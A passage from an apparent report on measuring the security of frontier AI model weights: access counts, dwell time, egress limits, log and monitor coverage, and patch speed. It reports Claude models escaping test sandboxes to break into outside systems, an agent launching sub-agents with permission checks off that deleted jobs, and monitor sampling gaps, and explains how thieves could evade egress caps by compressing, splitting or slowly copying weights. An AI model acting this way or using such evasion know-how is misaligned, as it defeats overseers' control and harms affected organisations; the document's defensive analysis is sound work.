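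The SL3 limits get stricter as the access gets more dangerous. Up to 100 people may run any code against the weights, on a server that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work freely with the weights on machines with no outside connection. Only 20 may make copies, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The limits don't cover customers' ordinary use of the model.

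RAND gives no calculation behind these numbers, and its experts disagreed about them. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND says restricted interfaces ease the trade-off between security and access, because researchers can keep working without being able to read the weights file. However, much existing software for debugging and studying how models work needs full access to the weights, so a developer would have to replace or rebuild it.

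The limits therefore work better as a starting point than as a pass mark. A company where 60 people can reach the weights only through a well-restricted interface may be safer than one where 30 people can read the file directly, and comparing headcounts alone would rank them in the wrong order.

### The controls Anthropic has published

Anthropic has published an outline of its weight security. It calls the protections for its more capable models AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a company tier distinct from RAND's SL3. Anthropic said in May 2025 that preparing for ASL-3 had involved more than 100 new controls, and the February 2026 report lists ten notable ones.

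Five of the ten limit who can use an access right, and from where. A second employee must approve requests for weights. Staff log in with phishing-resistant hardware keys, and only on company-approved devices. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, so a stolen credential should be useless on the thief's own computer.

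Three controls restrict where the weights can go: egress limits, a block on writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and barriers between networks of different sensitivity. The other two are software allowlisting, which lets employee devices run only pre-approved programs, and central logging with automatic checks for unusual activity.

The list leaves out most of what an access count needs, including the number of people with access, the number of copies and the egress rate. Anthropic removed part of its footnote on two-person approval "for public safety considerations", along with an appendix just before the section on weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone can bypass the approval rule. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do, so some existed then.

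A list of exceptions would show an attacker where to start, so there is good reason to keep such details private. The number of exceptions and how long each has been open would reveal much less, and an auditor bound to secrecy could check both.

### Who is an insider?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a post there titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to protect strongly against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka inferred from where Claude was sold that its weights were in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. He argued that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could get the weights out.

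Habryka did not think a theft of this kind was likely. He guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained because the promise covered such a theft.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds, without exception. According to Habryka, Clinton added by email that a May 2025 policy change addressed the objection. The change excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have permanent access, or can request temporary access, "to systems that process model weights". Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners, and he cited a US government definition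 of insider threats that seemed to him to support a broader reading than Habryka's.

Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the company's apparent reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not accept the larger figure. He had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and he did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had it. He admitted that he did not know why the policy referred instead to systems that process the weights. On his reading, the standard should still protect against cloud employees who can touch the machines but have no authorised access. He believed that Anthropic was protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

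Habryka's complaint about the wording is stronger than his accusation of a breach. If insiders include everyone who can reach the machines, Anthropic can meet its standard more easily, but it has promised nothing about a very large group of people. If insiders include only people with authorised access, the promise covers the cloud employees, and whether Anthropic kept that promise depends on its partners' security. Anthropic requires those partners to have equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections and approval for model deployments, but outsiders cannot inspect those controls.

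Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the old version committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic now calls its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid", so a breach of the old standard matters less than it did. But its February 2026 report repeats the definition of sophisticated insiders almost word for word, which still leaves unclear whether a partner's staff are insiders.

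The episode shows why an access count needs a precise definition. Habryka estimated that two readings of one definition gave figures that differed by a factor of at least twenty. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure but offered no number of his own. A usable definition would specify whose employees count, whether physical access is enough, and whether a person who can request access counts in the same way as one who already has it. The count should list partner staff on a separate line, using a figure the partner supplies. If the partner refuses, the line should be marked "unknown", because the board might read a blank as zero.

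### How the count misleads

Shared accounts make the count too low. If ten engineers use one login, the access system lists one holder, and the log records which account read the weights but not who was using it. RAND bans account sharing even at SL1. A company under pressure to lower its count might replace 50 individual permissions with one account shared by all 50 people, which would cut the reported figure from 50 to 1 while making security worse.

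Stale permissions are those that people keep after they change teams or finish a project. At SL2, RAND wants the security team to remove them frequently. They are easy to find on systems the company knows about. If 80 people have access and 22 used it in the last 90 days, the access of the other 58 is a candidate for removal. Removing it reduces risk, because a thief can use a dormant account just as well as an active one. But the count misses permissions on forgotten copies of the weights, so a falling headcount is weak evidence of better security unless the search for copies was thorough.

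The headcount can also fall because programs have taken over the work. Suppose a company goes from 60 people and 40 machine accounts to 25 people and 300 machine accounts in a year. A chart of people with access would show a 58% fall, although the number of accounts that can reach the weights more than tripled. No developer has published such figures for weights, but a shift from people to machine accounts is plausible. Anthropic reported that its staff increasingly let coding agents work autonomously, and that some of those agents ran outside sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can touch). It also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. A measure of an agent's access therefore has to include everything its credentials permit, even if its task needs only a small part.

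The formula for people does not fit machine accounts. Programs cannot be bribed, but 300 agents running the same code share the same flaws, so an attacker who can hijack one can probably hijack them all. It is more informative to count the distinct keys these accounts use and the people who can change their code. Many machine accounts also need permanent access, because a server that restarts overnight cannot wait for someone to approve its request. A developer could therefore truthfully report two-person approval for every human request while hundreds of programs load the weights without approval.

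## Dwell time, time to detect and time to respond

An access count measures how many ways a theft could begin. Once a theft begins, the outcome depends on whether the defender notices and stops it before the thief has a usable copy. Security teams report dwell time, time to detect and time to respond, which seem to measure whether the defender is fast enough, but teams often disagree about where each interval starts and ends.

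### One timeline from entry to containment

Suppose an intruder logs in with a stolen password at 02:00 on 3 March, explores the network for 17 days, and starts copying the weights at 02:00 on 20 March. An alert fires at 02:10, but the analyst on duty does not recognise it as a sign of an intrusion until 09:00. The team cuts the intruder off at 10:00.

| Interval | The clock starts at | The clock stops at | In the example |
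|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | The first entry, which investigators work out afterwards from logs | Discovery | 17 days 7 hours |
| Time to detect | The start of the harmful act, here the copying | Discovery | 7 hours |
| Time to respond | Discovery | Containment, when the intruder can do nothing more | 1 hour |

Many companies use "time to detect" to mean dwell time, so a board should ask which measure it is getting. Measuring from the start of copying is more useful for model weights.

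The defender's staff decide when discovery happened, and their choice can make either figure look better. If the team in the example counts the alert as discovery, its time to detect falls from seven hours to ten minutes and its time to respond rises from one hour to nearly eight. The sum is eight hours either way, so a board that receives the sum does not need to decide which discovery time is right, and the team cannot improve the result by choosing a different one.

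Containment needs a definition too. Cutting one connection is not containment if the intruder holds two other passwords.

### What Mandiant's figures show

The best-known dwell-time figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which investigates break-ins for companies that hire it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, gives a global median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) adds that the median was 146 days in 2015 and 10 days in 2023. After its long fall, the median has therefore risen two years in a row.

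How long an intrusion lasts depends heavily on who finds it. The 2024 medians below come from Google Cloud's summary of the previous edition, and the 2025 split comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

| Who found the intrusion | Share of cases, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
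| The victim | 43% | 52% | 10 days | about 9 days |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 43% | 34% | 26 days | 25 days |
| All cases, including those the attacker announced | 100% | 100% | 11 days | 14 days |

The 2025 split needs checking against the full report before anyone quotes it to a board. Help Net Security says that the median dwell time for intrusions spotted by outsiders rose from 11 days in 2024, but Google's figure for that year is 26 days. The 11 looks like the overall median copied into the wrong place. The article therefore suggests that outsiders became much slower to spot intrusions, when the figure barely moved.

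If the split is right, the median for each group fell by a day and more cases moved into the faster group, but the overall median rose by three days. The overall median can move differently from the group medians because medians do not combine the way averages do. Mandiant found slightly fewer intrusions that ended within a week and more that lasted between a week and six months, which can have this effect. Attackers announced the remaining 14% of cases themselves, and those may also have taken longer to surface.

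Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers who take jobs under false identities. Both had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the attackers it observed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also cites attackers' growing skill at evading defences. These explanations have different consequences for a developer. If only the mix of cases changed, an ordinary company may be detecting intruders as quickly as before.

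For model weights, a dwell time of 122 days is a better reference point than the overall median of 14 days. In 2025 attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases, and in 2024 the median dwell time across all cases that attackers announced was five days. Ransomware therefore pulls the overall median down, and its growth probably explains part of the improvement since 2015. A weight thief sends no ransom demand, so a developer that compares its dwell time with the 14-day median is comparing itself partly with victims who learned of the intrusion from the attacker.

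### Why the average is a poor indicator

Most intrusions are short and a few are extremely long, so the long ones dominate the mean. Suppose a company finds five intrusions in a quarter, lasting 2, 4, 6, 9 and 14 days. The mean is 7 days and the median is 6. If the last one had lasted 393 days instead, the mean would be 83 days and the median would still be 6. Mandiant reports 393 days as the average dwell time for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment where ordinary security software cannot run.

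The median resists outliers, but it still varies a lot when there are few cases. Suppose half of all intrusions at a company last between 4 and 50 days, a quarter are shorter and a quarter longer. If the company finds five per quarter, the chance that the quarterly median falls below 4 days or above 50 is about 21%, even if its security has not changed. The board would see an apparent dramatic improvement or failure about once every five quarters. A frontier developer with good defences might find only one or two serious intrusions a year, which would make quarterly trends meaningless.

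Engineers who run large websites use a similar measure, mean time to recover (MTTR), which is the average time needed to restore a service after an outage. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Štěpán Davidovič of Google tested whether MTTR reliably shows improvement. He took outage records from three internet companies, randomly divided each company's outages into two groups and shortened every outage in one group by 10%, repeating this many times. For two of the companies, the group with the shortened outages still had the longer average in more than a third of the runs. A manager who bought a tool that cut outages by a tenth would therefore often have seen MTTR get worse.

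The 2021 report from the VOID, a public database of software incident reports, reached a similar conclusion using incidents from hundreds of organisations. Its 2022 report also found no dependable relationship between an incident's duration and its severity. These studies cover outages, which customers usually notice within minutes, so the start times are fairly reliable. Start times for intrusions are less reliable because attackers hide them.

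Average dwell time also leaves out intrusions that nobody has discovered. A company might find six intrusions in a year, lasting 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days, then install better monitoring and find three older ones that had been running for 200, 300 and 400 days. Its mean dwell time would rise from 5.5 days to 104, and its median from 5 to 8. The company would be safer because it had expelled three intruders, but the figures it reported to its board would look far worse. A security chief whose bonus depended on dwell time would therefore have a reason not to look for long-running intrusions.

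Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2026, although the intruder was its own software. During supposedly isolated security tests, Claude models reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic started reviewing test transcripts on 23 July and found incidents going back to April, a delay of about three months. US congressman Rep. Casar then asked in a follow-up letter whether the company could affirm that the three incidents it had reported were the only ones (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the first review had missed a batch of transcripts, one of which recorded a fourth incident, a break-in from January. The longest known delay rose from about three months to about seven because Anthropic had searched more thoroughly.

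Poor logs can also make dwell time look shorter than it was, because investigators date the break-in from the oldest trace they can find. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days and an intruder has been inside for 393, the surviving logs cover only the last quarter of the intrusion, and the team may record a dwell time of 90 days or less. Mandiant calls standard 90-day retention insufficient. The median espionage case lasts 122 days, so 90 days of logs would miss the beginning of more than half of such cases.

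### Detection against copying time

A developer can avoid most of these problems by comparing its speed with the thief's instead of with other companies'. Let *S* be the size of the weights in bytes and *r* the fastest rate, in bits per second, at which data can leave. A full copy takes 8*S* ÷ *r* seconds. If *D* is the time to detect, counted from the start of the copying, and *R* is the time to respond, the defender stops the theft only if

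*D* + *R* < 8*S* ÷ *r*

Copying a 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit and 18.5 days at 10 megabits. The team in the earlier example needed eight hours, so it would have lost the whole model at either of the two faster speeds. At 10 megabits, the intruder would have copied 36 gigabytes in that time, less than 2% of the file.

Rearranging the same inequality gives the highest egress limit that a given detection speed can support. The last column assumes that the thief needs only 500 gigabytes, for reasons explained below.

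| Detection plus response time | Highest safe limit, full 2 terabytes | Highest safe limit, 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 556 megabits per second | 139 megabits per second |
| 3 days | 62 | 15 |
| 14 days | 13 | 3.3 |
| 122 days | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The last two rows use Mandiant's medians and pessimistically assume that copying begins on the day of entry. An egress limit gives little protection to a company that notices intruders at ordinary speed, because a network that may send out only 0.4 megabits per second is close to having no connection.

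This gives a board a justified limit, which dwell time alone can't. A developer that caps egress at 10 megabits per second knows that detection and response together must take well under 18.5 days. If tests show the total approaching that limit, the developer can speed up detection or lower the cap. Anthropic has described the same idea, saying in a passage reproduced by the third-party website AI for Less Suffering that rate limits let it "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". It wrote that it expected to reach sufficiently low limits, which suggests that it had not reached them when it activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025.

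Thieves can shorten the copying time in several ways, most obviously by compressing the weights. RAND notes that weights stored at four bits each still work fairly well. At that precision, a 2-terabyte model kept at 16 bits shrinks to 500 gigabytes, and copying it at 10 megabits per second takes 4.6 days instead of 18.5. If the model is also of a type in which a quarter of the weights would be dangerous on their own, the thief needs only 125 gigabytes, which takes 28 hours to copy. These savings might not combine fully, and someone may notice the computing time used to compress a model inside the developer's network. Still, the safe assumption for setting a limit is closer to one day than to eighteen.

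A thief can defeat a per-machine cap by splitting the copy across machines. Twenty servers each sending 10 megabits per second move 200 in total, which cuts the copying time from 18.5 days to 22 hours. The cap therefore has to cover all traffic leaving the protected network. A thief can also copy slowly. At 1 megabit per second the full copy takes 185 days, and no single day's traffic looks unusual, so an alert that fires only on large transfers would never go off. The defence is to keep a running total for each destination and account over months.

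Legitimate transfers are harder to deal with. A developer that wants to deliver a new 2-terabyte model to a cloud partner within an hour needs a route that carries about 4.4 gigabits per second. If an intruder can use that route, its speed is the *r* in the inequality, whatever the official cap. The egress figure reported to the board should therefore be the speed of the fastest route out, including routes exempt from the cap. This analysis does not apply to the physical theft of disks from a data centre.

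### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows how much the three intervals can differ for the same event. The company described it in its August 2026 risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, summarise the account.

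A few contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and grade training examples. They exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. This access was possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the flaw the same day. Nobody took weights or reached customer data.

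The press had reported months earlier on what is probably the same incident. On 22 April SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

| Measurement | Result | How it looks |
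|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 90 minutes or less | Excellent |
| Dwell time | Several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview | Poor |
| Who found it | An outsider | Poor |
| Weights stolen | None | Good, but the key did not give access to them |

Two weeks is 336 hours, more than 200 times the 90-minute response time. A developer that reported only time to respond would have shown good results that quarter, even though almost all the risk the contractors created came from the weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew. The 90-minute figure is Anthropic's own, and it depends on whether the clock started when Anthropic received the tip or when it confirmed it.

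The good result in the last row came from the contractors' limited access, not fast detection. Their key only let them send prompts and read answers. If the same flaw had exposed the weight files, two weeks would have been long enough to copy a 2-terabyte model 75 times at 1 gigabit per second, or about three quarters of it at 10 megabits per second. Copying a four-bit version would have taken five days even at the slower speed.

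The model break-ins described earlier followed the same pattern. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day its review turned up suspicious transcripts, but the earliest incidents were already months old. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, thezvi (2026) points out that the company had not noticed 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a review, and asks whether it would notice the next problem. The same question applies to other developers, most of which have published much less about their failures.

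### Log coverage

Detection time means little for systems that nobody monitors, so it should be reported with log coverage. Log coverage is the share of systems holding or able to reach the weights whose complete logs arrive in a central store that an intruder can't erase. As with EDR coverage, an incomplete inventory would overstate the figure, so the denominator should be the list used for the effective-access count.

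Anthropic reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 its blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback vendors, which involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the recording of flagged messages, so the platform's flag count for those eleven months would have been zero whether or not there was misuse. Anthropic could check for misuse later only because it had kept the transcripts. It ran another model over them and found no clearly concerning misuse.

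In another case, described by rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the company was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own work but cannot confirm this because there is no record. Nobody could reliably calculate an intruder's dwell time on a system without such records either.

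A developer may also collect a log without examining all of it. Anthropic's automated monitors read all of some kinds of internal traffic, 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which models use tools, and 0.02% of the remainder. If a monitor reads a random share of transcripts and always recognises a harmful one, its chance of catching at least one follows the same formula as an attacker's chance of controlling at least one access holder. For ten harmful transcripts, that chance is 94% at a 25% sampling rate but only 2% at 0.2%. All the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. These monitors look for misbehaving models rather than theft, but the same calculation applies to a log of file reads. Because reads of the weights should be rare, a developer can examine every one.

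A useful coverage figure therefore includes the share of relevant systems that send logs, the share of those logs that a person or tool examines, and the number of days the company keeps them. Mandiant recommends regularly testing that critical systems produce the expected records, and alerting when a log unexpectedly stops, because attackers switch off logging to hide. It is easy to automatically track the time since each critical system last sent a record, and doing so shows a failure within minutes.

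### Planted test events

Real intrusions are too few, and too often undiscovered, to show how fast a team detects theft, so the developer can simulate them. The security team uses a test account to read a decoy weight file, or tries to send a large file of random numbers to an outside address, and records when someone notices and when someone blocks it. Some tests should run outside working hours, such as on Sunday nights. Because the team knows when each test started and how many it ran, it can also count the ones nobody detected.

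The board should see the share of tests in which the team detected and stopped the transfer before the copy finished, because an average could hide the tests in which it failed. Suppose the egress limit is 100 megabits per second, so a 2-terabyte copy takes about 44 hours. In nine tests out of ten the team stops the transfer within an hour, and in the tenth it takes 60 hours. The average is at most 6.9 hours, well under the copying time, even though the whole model would have been stolen in one test out of ten.

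If the team catches 20 planted events out of 20, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86% at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 60 tests without a miss to raise that lower bound to 95%. Short automated tests make that many feasible in a year. Full red-team exercises can't be run that often, but their detection rates are better evidence of how the team would do against a determined attacker. The planted events also resemble only the thefts that the security team has thought of, and the team will get better at catching its own tests. Someone outside the team should therefore write some of the tests and choose when to run them.

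## Unpatched vulnerabilities and patch speed in AI infrastructure

An intruder inside a developer's network often has to take over several machines before reaching the weights, and can do so by exploiting unpatched software flaws. In Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). They made up 31% of known entry points, up from 20% a year earlier (CyberScoop, *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*). Criminals after money caused 88% of those breaches, so the figures apply only loosely to weight thieves, though patching speed was also a good predictor in the insurance studies.

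The number of open critical flaws is the easiest patching figure to report but a poor indicator of risk to model weights, partly because of what "critical" means.

### Severity, likelihood and known use

A publicly reported flaw normally gets an identifier called a CVE number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10. The score is higher if an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, without a password or a user's help, and if success gives control of the machine or its data. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or more is critical. The base score does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, warns that it "should not be used alone to assess risk".

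The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* explains that each flaw also gets a percentile, which is its rank among all flaws. Anyone reporting an EPSS figure should specify which of the two it is, because attackers ignore most flaws and a flaw at the 90th percentile can still have a low probability of attack.

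Since 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It had more than 1,500 entries in February 2026. A KEV listing is stronger evidence than a forecast of exploitation, but it comes only after attackers have used the flaw against someone.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two ways of choosing which flaws to fix. Fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean fixing 51% of all published flaws. Attackers would try to exploit only 6% of those in the following 30 days, and the policy would still miss a quarter of the flaws they tried to exploit. An EPSS cut-off that caught about as many would mean fixing 6% of published flaws, 47% of which attackers would try to exploit in that period. Empirical Security builds EPSS, so it has an interest in the result.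 It also counts exploitation broadly, at about 12,000 flaws a month, several times as many as the whole KEV list contains.

The EPSS model also changes. Empirical Security reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that the version due in June 2026 scored 0.633 on its accuracy test, compared with 0.514 for the old version and about 0.025 for random guessing. A developer that counts flaws above an EPSS cut-off should recalculate its earlier figures when the version changes, or the trend may jump for reasons unrelated to its security.

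EPSS has a more serious weakness for weight security, because it relies on observed attacks. If only a few AI companies run a piece of software, a state could exploit a flaw in it against one of them without the attack being seen often enough to raise the score. EPSS is therefore better for identifying urgent patches on machines near the weights than for deciding which patches can wait.

### Forty critical flaws or two

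Suppose developer A has 40 open critical flaws, each on a separate machine with no connection to the network that holds the weights. Developer B has two, on separate hosts, and anyone who controls either host can open the weight storage directly. All the flaws have been open for 30 days.

| Measure | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Open critical flaws | 40 | 2 |
| Open critical flaws one step from the weights | 0 | 2 |
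| Days of exposure on machines with a route to the weights | 0 | 60 |

Days of exposure are the sum of the days each flaw has been open on each machine with a route to the weights. For B, that is 2 × 30 = 60. The raw count makes A look 20 times worse, although B is in far more danger of losing its weights.

A's zero is correct only if the isolation is real. If one machine in twenty shares an administrator's laptop or an update server with the weight network, A has two flaws with a route to the weights and the same 60 days as B. The list of machines with a route should come from the diagram used to count effective access, and someone should test the isolation rather than rely on the label. The total should also include lower-rated flaws on those machines, because CVSS rates each flaw separately and an attacker can combine two moderate ones.

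The raw count also depends on who scores the flaws. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, used to add its own severity score to every flaw submitted to its National Vulnerability Database. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since April 2026 NIST has promptly analysed only priority flaws, and it no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitting organisation has already given one. A company that relied on NIST's scores could see its number of critical flaws change because a different body now rates them.

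On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security found at least 1,983 vulnerabilities whose CVE numbers were already public but which had no record in the official CVE list. Tools that read only that list would miss them.

### Half-life and overdue flaws

Patch latency, the time from a fix becoming available to its installation, can be misleading when averaged over only the fixes already installed. Suppose fixes come out for 100 flaws, and a team installs 40 of them after five days and leaves the other 60 for three months. During that time, it reports an average of five days. If it then installs the other 60 on day 100, the average rises to 62 days, even though all the flaws are now patched.

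Half-life avoids this by keeping unfixed flaws in the denominator. For all the flaws whose fixes came out in a given period, let *S*(*t*) be the share still open *t* days after their fixes came out. The half-life is the first *t* at which *S*(*t*) is 50% or less. In the example, 60% are still open at day 90, so the team should report a half-life of "more than 90 days".

Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records that show what share of flaws remain open over time. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases, each being one flaw on one machine, were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. If teams fixed cases at a constant rate, those figures would imply half-lives of about 18 and 15 days. At the slower rate, only about 3% would remain open after 90 days, but Abbasi puts the share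 with no near-term prospect of a fix at 9%. A half-life does not show these long-open cases, so it should be reported with the age of the oldest open flaw on any machine with a route to the weights.

Verizon's own figures are worse. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws they had, down from 38%, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi reports a median of nine days from detection to closure, unchanged from the year before. The gap probably arises because Qualys counts each machine separately, while Verizon seems to count a flaw as fixed only once an organisation has fixed it on every machine. If a team patches 99 of 100 machines, the flaw is 99% fixed by the first method and unfixed by the second. The second method is more useful for systems near the weights, where one unpatched machine is enough for an attacker to get in.

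The 32-day baseline is less certain. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*, on the 2025 edition, gives 32 days as the median for internet-facing network devices specifically. The reported rise to 43 days may therefore compare different groups of flaws.

Overdue known-exploited flaws are simpler to report. The indicator is the number of KEV flaws open past a deadline on machines with a route to the weights, and any value above zero calls for action. The deadline is a matter of judgement, but a CISA (2026) directive provides a public reference point. It requires US civilian agencies to rank flaws by whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on KEV, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. From 7 December 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, agencies will have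 three days to deal with a flaw on an internet-facing system that attackers are using and can automate. If the flaw gives total control, they must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns against reading them as a schedule for every company. A developer that copied the directive unchanged would also treat flaws on its most valuable machines as less urgent, because machines that store weights should never be publicly exposed. It should consider the number of steps from each machine to the weights instead of public exposure. Cloud partners may soon have similar figures to share, because FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making its matching rules mandatory by the same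 date.

### What AI developers run

Training and serving a large model takes software that most companies do not have. Drivers let the operating system use GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. They run with very high privileges, so a flaw in one can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Many developers also run their software in containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine, and rely on an NVIDIA toolkit to connect containers to GPUs.

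In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in its Container Toolkit with a CVSS score of 9.0 that let a malicious container reach the host machine's files. Wiz, which found the flaw, estimated that about a third of cloud environments had a vulnerable version. The fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA released another in February 2025. A developer that installed the first fix on the day it came out would have recorded a patch latency of zero, but its machines would have stayed open to a variant of the attack for more than four months.

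Cluster schedulers decide which machines run which jobs. Because they run code that users submit, a missing login check is as serious as almost any bug. Ray, a popular open-source system for spreading AI work across machines, accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it over the network. This became public in November 2023 as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a flaw because it meant Ray to run only inside a trusted network, and it did not issue a patch at the time. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray servers for about seven months. Many scanning tools did not flag the disputed entry, so a company's vulnerability report could have shown no problems even though anyone could run jobs on its cluster.

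Model-serving software keeps the weights in memory while it handles customers' requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) tracked more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, including 212 in serving software such as vLLM and Ollama. Nearly a quarter of those 212 came from interfaces with no login or from bugs that attackers can use to make a server send requests for them. Such flaws can let an attacker extract checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

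Tools for building AI agents had far more flaws (782), but many of these tools should have no route to weight storage. A flaw in one of them would still add as much to a count of "AI vulnerabilities" as a flaw in a machine that serves models. Google had confirmed attacks on only a handful of the AI-related flaws. One of these, in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models, gave attackers control of the host and its credentials.

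Servers also contain management controllers, small separate computers that let administrators restart or reinstall a machine remotely even when its main system is off. In June 2025, CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. MegaRAC is controller firmware (low-level software built into hardware) that several server makers use, and the flaw let an attacker skip the login. A scan of the operating system can miss these controllers, so the inventory needs a separate line for them and for other firmware.

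Patching drivers and firmware usually requires a restart, which may interrupt a training run spread across thousands of GPUs. If a developer trains for 90 days, installs updates only at the end, and fixes come out evenly over the run, a flaw stays unpatched for an average of 45 days after its fix is released. Stopping to patch on days 30 and 60 as well cuts the average to 15 days. With 10,000 GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each and two hours lost per stop, the two extra stops cost 2 × 2 × 10,000 × $2 = $80,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

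A new driver may slow a training run, change its results or crash it, so engineers want days of testing before they install it. Some delay is reasonable, but the exposure total should still include the postponed flaw, along with the reason for the delay and an end date. Moving the flaw to a list of accepted exceptions shrinks the backlog without reducing the risk.

### How much time defenders have

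Mandiant's figures on time to exploit seem to leave no time for patching. According to Help Net Security, the average interval between a patch's release and the first known attack was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attacks began before the patch was released.

This average combines zero-days, which attackers use before a fix exists, with flaws that attackers first exploit afterwards. Patching faster helps only against the later attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives separate monthly counts from Google that allow a rough split. In 2025 attackers began exploiting about 10.5 flaws a month, 8 of them as zero-days. In the first eight months of 2026 they began exploiting 18 a month, 11 of them as zero-days. Flaws first exploited after disclosure therefore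 rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, and from roughly a quarter of the total to nearly two fifths. By this measure patch speed mattered more in 2026 than in 2025, even though zero-days were still the majority.

Attackers can start exploiting a flaw within days of its disclosure. An AI research agent found CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, which companies use to manage privileged access. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

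| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
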